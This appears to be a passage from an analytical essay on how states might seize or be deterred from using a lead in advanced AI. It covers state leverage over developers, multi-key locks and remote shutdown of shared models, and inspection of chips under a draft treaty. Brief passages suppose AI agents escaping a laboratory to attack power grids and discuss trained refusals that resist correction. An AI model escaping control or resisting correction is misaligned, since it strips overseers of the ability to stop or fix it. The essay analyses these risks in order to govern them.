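On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief could help agencies learn what the laboratories were building and whether foreign spies had reached them, which would help the government notice an important system sooner. The president can set up such a body himself, but only Congress can give it new powers to seize companies or dictate what they build. Clayton's appointment is therefore better evidence of growing official attention than of a planned takeover.

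### China's hold over its developers

The Chinese government has more ways to influence its AI companies, which have far less chance of resisting in court. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Under rules from 2023, developers must pass a security assessment before releasing to the public any generative AI that could influence public opinion. The Communist Party has branches inside many companies. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a seat on the subsidiary's board.

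Beijing can also put pressure on a company through other parts of its business. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in a speech. The American government also acted soon after a prominent executive's criticism in 2026. However, Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued, whereas Ant had no realistic prospect of winning one.

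China may also find it easier to keep researchers at home. The technology publication The Information reported in 2025 that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had been told to hand in their passports. Travel limits can stop researchers from joining foreign laboratories, though they don't ensure that the researchers do good work at home.

These powers don't prove that Beijing has taken control of any leading model. Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their best models, so foreign governments can run them too, which reduces any advantage the Chinese state gains from them. The state could order companies to stop releasing weights once a model seemed important enough. Outsiders might learn little about such an order, since a Chinese company is unlikely to publish its correspondence with the defence ministry.

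American observers therefore see more open conflict between a company and the state in the United States than in China. But a company that expects to lose any argument with officials may comply before they threaten it, so more open conflict does not mean that the American government is more coercive.

### Evidence of intent

The Anthropic dispute shows that the American government was willing to use security powers against a developer that rejected its terms. It is weak evidence that the government wants to dominate other countries. The disputed uses were mass surveillance of Americans, which is domestic, and autonomous weapons, which could serve conquest but could equally serve defence or an ordinary war.

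The Department of War's decision to remove Claude is also hard to reconcile with a plan to seize the most powerful AI available, because a government with such a plan would have a strong reason to keep Claude. But officials may have believed that other companies could replace it, so the decision does not show what they would do if one laboratory had a system that nobody else could match.

Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reported that the US armed forces used Claude in the 2026 operation that captured Maduro. If so, the United States has already used a general-purpose AI model while removing a foreign leader by force. But Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had overthrown governments in weaker countries long before it had AI. There is no public evidence that Claude made the operation possible or influenced the decision to carry it out.

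Project Meridian, an advisory group that Hegseth commissioned on 30 September, may also provide evidence. It was asked to assess emerging technologies and recommend ways to maintain America's military advantage, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. Elon Musk is one of its leaders, and Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, oversees it. Most powerful states try to stay ahead of their rivals, so the stated aim is weak evidence of what the group would recommend doing with a large lead.

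Three watchdog organisations have sued to make the group follow federal rules on open meetings and records. On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its documents, describing its activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public".

A foreign government must judge American intentions without those documents. It can see that an American company refused the armed forces, won a court case against them and still listed its shares for a very large sum. Those events would support Karl Mueller's suggestion that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AI built by private companies. But it can also see that the department replaced the company's model and persuaded an appeals court to uphold the exclusion.

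The lack of a public plan for domination is only modestly reassuring, because a government would probably keep such a plan secret. NSC 68, which weighed a preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1950, stayed classified until 1975.

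## Proposals for making seizure less attractive, 2025–2026

Safeguards against coups make it harder for a leader to turn early general AI on other countries, because they add obstacles inside the state. Most other recent proposals are meant to shrink or shorten the advantage of an early lead, deter states from abusing that advantage, or ease the fears that push states to act first.

### Why a promise is not enough

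If the United States promised never to use AI to destroy another country's independence, China would learn very little from the promise. A government that planned to attack as soon as it was ready would make the same promise as a sincere one, because both would want to avoid a preventive attack in the meantime.

Patell and Guest explain why a leading state can't prove its good intentions by spending money that it can't recover whatever it does later, although states often use spending to show that they are serious. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a peaceful leader. It is worth 150 to an aggressive leader, which also gains a chance to dominate everyone else. The peaceful leader will pay at most 50 to prove its intentions, and the aggressive one will pay the same to appear peaceful.

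A penalty that applies only if the leading state breaks its word could work, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. Public anger is unlikely to produce a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that had just become stronger than all of them.

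Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could offer collateral. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Money would be weaker collateral, because AI might make the United States much richer. A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of annual American output, but would be only 0.3 percent if AI multiplied output by ten.

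Keeping American chips abroad has weaknesses too. If half the chips were abroad and the host cut off access, the United States would lose half its computing power, but it would keep its know-how and could still run its models on its remaining chips at home. The host would also need to be strong enough to resist American pressure, and few countries are.

Another approach is to make an attack impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave, and train the models to refuse orders that violate it. But anyone who holds a model's weights can remove these refusals for little money. A rival country would have to check that the known models still refused such orders and that no secret model existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent materials or engines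 that engineers could turn into weapons.

The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of AI, so every model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. A technique that fixed a model's behaviour so firmly could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones, and it might stop people from correcting mistakes.

The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it would be to adopt such limits in the United States. The Department of War rejected two contractual limits on Claude, so it is unlikely to welcome a model that judges for itself whether an operation violates another country's sovereignty.

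Some measures need no new technology. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution, let more members of Congress see secret AI weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A consultation law would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a cyber campaign run by AI might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

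Patell and Guest concede that no single measure would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But real rivals are less certain. Suppose China sees a 30 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. China would put the overall risk at 6 percent, and measures that halved the chance of such use would reduce that risk to 3 percent. Reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

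This is a good answer to the objection that restraint is useless because it can't be perfect. It works less well against sabotage, which a rival may attempt even if it sees little risk of conquest.

### Giving rivals a share

Foreign ownership would let rivals gain from the leader's success, whereas restraint requires them to believe that they will not lose. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop general AI and that people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, be free to buy shares. In his example, a single country might hold up to 20 percent. The host government would still regulate the company, vet its staff and block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

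These proposals mainly aim to change what a rival loses by interfering. In the earlier example of sabotage, an attempt with an even chance of success was worth 30 to the rival, and waiting was worth 10. If the rival also held shares in the AI company, and successful sabotage would make them worthless, waiting would be better only if the shares were worth more than 40. If the shares were a 20 percent stake, the company would have to be worth more than 200. If the rival also saw only an even chance that the United States would honour the shares, the company would have to be worth more than 400.

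Shares might also restrain the host government, because many powerful people in the host country would own them and lose money if the government took over the company. Bostrom thinks established property law may survive rapid AI progress better than an institution invented for the purpose. He also suggests putting some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promises.

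One objection is that a government can override shareholders in a crisis. During the First World War, the United States seized thousands of German-owned chemical patents, and American firms then obtained licences to use them. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956 even though the British government was its largest shareholder, and Britain and France failed to recover the canal by invading. Egypt later paid compensation, but the prospect of compensation would not reassure a country that feared conquest.

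Bostrom claims only that legal devices, treaties and overseas assets could make expropriation harder and more expensive, not impossible. That may be enough in an ordinary political dispute, but in a war over Taiwan the US government would probably freeze Chinese-owned shares within days.

Foreign owners might also have little say. In one illustration, Bostrom gives ordinary shares one vote each and founders' shares 1,000. If all other shares were ordinary, someone whose founders' shares made up 0.1 percent of the company could outvote all the other owners combined. Even with more votes, foreign owners could not stop the host country's army from buying the company's products, so China might receive dividends from a company whose AI the United States was using against it.

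The version with a single leading company would also allow the host to restrict competitors' access to advanced chips so that the chosen company could build a large lead. China might reasonably see shares in that company as poor compensation for losing the chance to build its own.

### Building it together

A joint project would divide the prize among states, leaving less for each. Proposals often follow the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together, or of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964.

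States have most reason to share when nobody knows who will win. Suppose a state gains 100 by winning a race and loses 100 by coming second, while a joint project would bring it 50 for certain. If its probability of winning is *p*, the race is worth on average 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. The state should join the project unless it is more than 75 percent sure of winning, but a state well ahead may be that sure.

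The history of Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium, suggests how to persuade a leading country to share its technology. The American member began with 61 percent of the shares, which other countries accepted because the United States had most of the technology. A permanent agreement limited any member to 40 percent of the votes from 1973. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, so the consortium shared the technology mainly among countries already on reasonable terms. An AI project without China would do little to ease China's fear of American dominance.

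The members would also have to stop the host from taking everything. They could encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could run it without keys from, say, three of five governments. But a model has to be decrypted to do useful work, and a host that controlled the building might copy it then. Bostrom mentions a related mechanism that would let enough of the key-holders together switch off the hardware remotely. This would protect the members only if the host could not replace the shutdown controls.

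Shared oversight of national projects would be easier to arrange than a joint project, since each country would keep its own laboratory and admit foreign inspectors. It would also be less intrusive than the Baruch Plan of 1946. But inspectors could only report a seizure, whereas a joint project with a working lock might prevent one.

### Agreeing not to build superhuman AI

A treaty could remove the largest incentive for seizure by preventing any state from building superintelligence. In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and banned research that brought superhuman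 AI closer or made cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, many times fewer than the leading models of 2025 probably took, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

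If an H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone with a cluster too small to need declaring therefore could not train a forbidden model quickly by today's methods.

Inspectors would begin with the chip supply. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, the fast memory they use and the machines that print their circuits, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to declared data centres. They would check serial numbers at those centres against sales records, and use satellite images, power use and informants to look for hidden sites.

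The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. A developer would later show inspectors the data and code behind a training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the records. To protect commercial secrets, they could do this on trusted computers inside the data centre.

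A small error in counting chips could matter a great deal. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100 and inspectors could account for 99 percent, the missing 200,000 could do 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. At a single site, they would need perhaps 280 megawatts and would be hard to hide. Spread over 100 sites, they would need less than 3 megawatts per site, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre, although slow connections between the sites would make training harder.

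Inspectors would also miss advances that need few chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, then after three years a permitted training run would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, and proposes to watch for banned research through interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence work. A government could still hide a few dozen mathematicians far more easily than a data centre. The MIRI team thought that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will was missing.

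If the treaty succeeded, it would create a different problem by lengthening the transition period. It would stop AI from becoming superhuman while people kept using existing models. By the time governments signed, those models might already be early general AI, which a state could use against its rivals without breaking the limits on training.

Defenders of a ban can answer that existing models would give a state a much smaller advantage than superhuman AI would, and that rivals would have time to adapt. This argument is strong when the rival is a nuclear power, but less reassuring for a weaker neighbour.

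### Giving the models away

Publishing a model's weights directly shortens the leader's advantage, because a state gains little from seizing something everyone can download. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's release of its models by arguing that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought hostile governments could steal the models even if Meta kept them closed.

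Some of the lead would remain, because the state with the most chips could still run the most copies of the public model and train it further on secret data. But rivals could study the model's abilities, which might reduce the uncertainty that makes governments expect the worst.

Publishing a model's weights also gives terrorists and criminals access to the model, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If five governments have a dangerous model and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. If 1,000 groups have it and each has only a 0.1 percent chance, the combined chance is about 63 percent.

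A developer could give defenders the model a few months before releasing it widely, so that they could repair software before attackers got the same tools. But the defenders would then have the kind of temporary lead that wide release was supposed to prevent. A developer could also let foreigners use the model over the internet without giving them the weights. This would let the developer block dangerous requests, but its government could cut other countries off whenever it chose.

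### The US–China dialogue

By autumn 2026, China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to much less than any of these proposals. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to a 24 September statement by China's commerce ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

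After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week, *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, reported that the countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House described much the same agreement but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as given in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, did not include that claim.

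In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China would keep competing but needed to work together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed more ambitious aims: a shared definition of major risks, rules on what each side must report and how soon, and consequences for a side that failed to report.

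When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

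UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled the next formal round for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month, and neither government appeared to have published a result by the start of December.

An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese power stations, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Beijing would also have to believe Washington, and it might not, because a government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway system.

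Neither the channel nor the promise of human control does much to prevent domination. A leader who personally orders an AI-run attack on another country has still kept a human involved. The dialogue might give officials the contacts they need to negotiate stronger limits. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt freer to approve talks because he was confident the United States was ahead.

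### What a leading state would accept

A state that already held the lead would find the incident channel the easiest of these proposals to accept, because it requires almost nothing of the state and leaves its lead intact. The United States has agreed to such a channel while it believed it was ahead. Foreign investment might also be acceptable, since it brings in money and keeps the company under the leading state's laws. Washington would be more reluctant to let China buy a large stake, and promising never to take over the company would mean giving up the option it finds tempting.

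The leader would probably make public promises and perhaps adopt new consultation rules, but not put half its chips under another country's control. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept measures that limited its sovereignty so deeply. The United States might join a project in which it had most of the votes, as it did with Intelsat, but its rivals would have less reason to join. Wide release is the least attractive option to a leader, which would give up its advantage at once and get nothing binding in return. Companies and countries that are behind have more to gain from it.

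The country leading in AI might want a treaty against superhuman AI for its own safety if it feared losing control of its next system, particularly if the treaty let it keep the best existing models and most of the chips. The country in second place might refuse on those terms, because the treaty would keep it in second place. India objected for a similar reason to the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having any.

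Fear of war could also persuade a leading state to give up its lead. If it valued keeping the lead at 100, a ruinous war at −500, and giving up the lead without compensation at 0, it would do better to give up the lead if it thought keeping it carried more than a one in six chance of that war. Credible threats of sabotage might have a similar effect, though they could also persuade the state to hurry.

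States may find these bargains easiest to make before anyone knows who will be ahead, but an early promise binds the eventual winner only if breaking it would still hurt the winner once it is ahead. Britain had no way to enforce Roosevelt's promise to share atomic work. Chips on foreign soil, or a lock that needs several governments' keys, would give other countries a way to enforce such promises, as long as the leader could not take back control of the chips or the lock.
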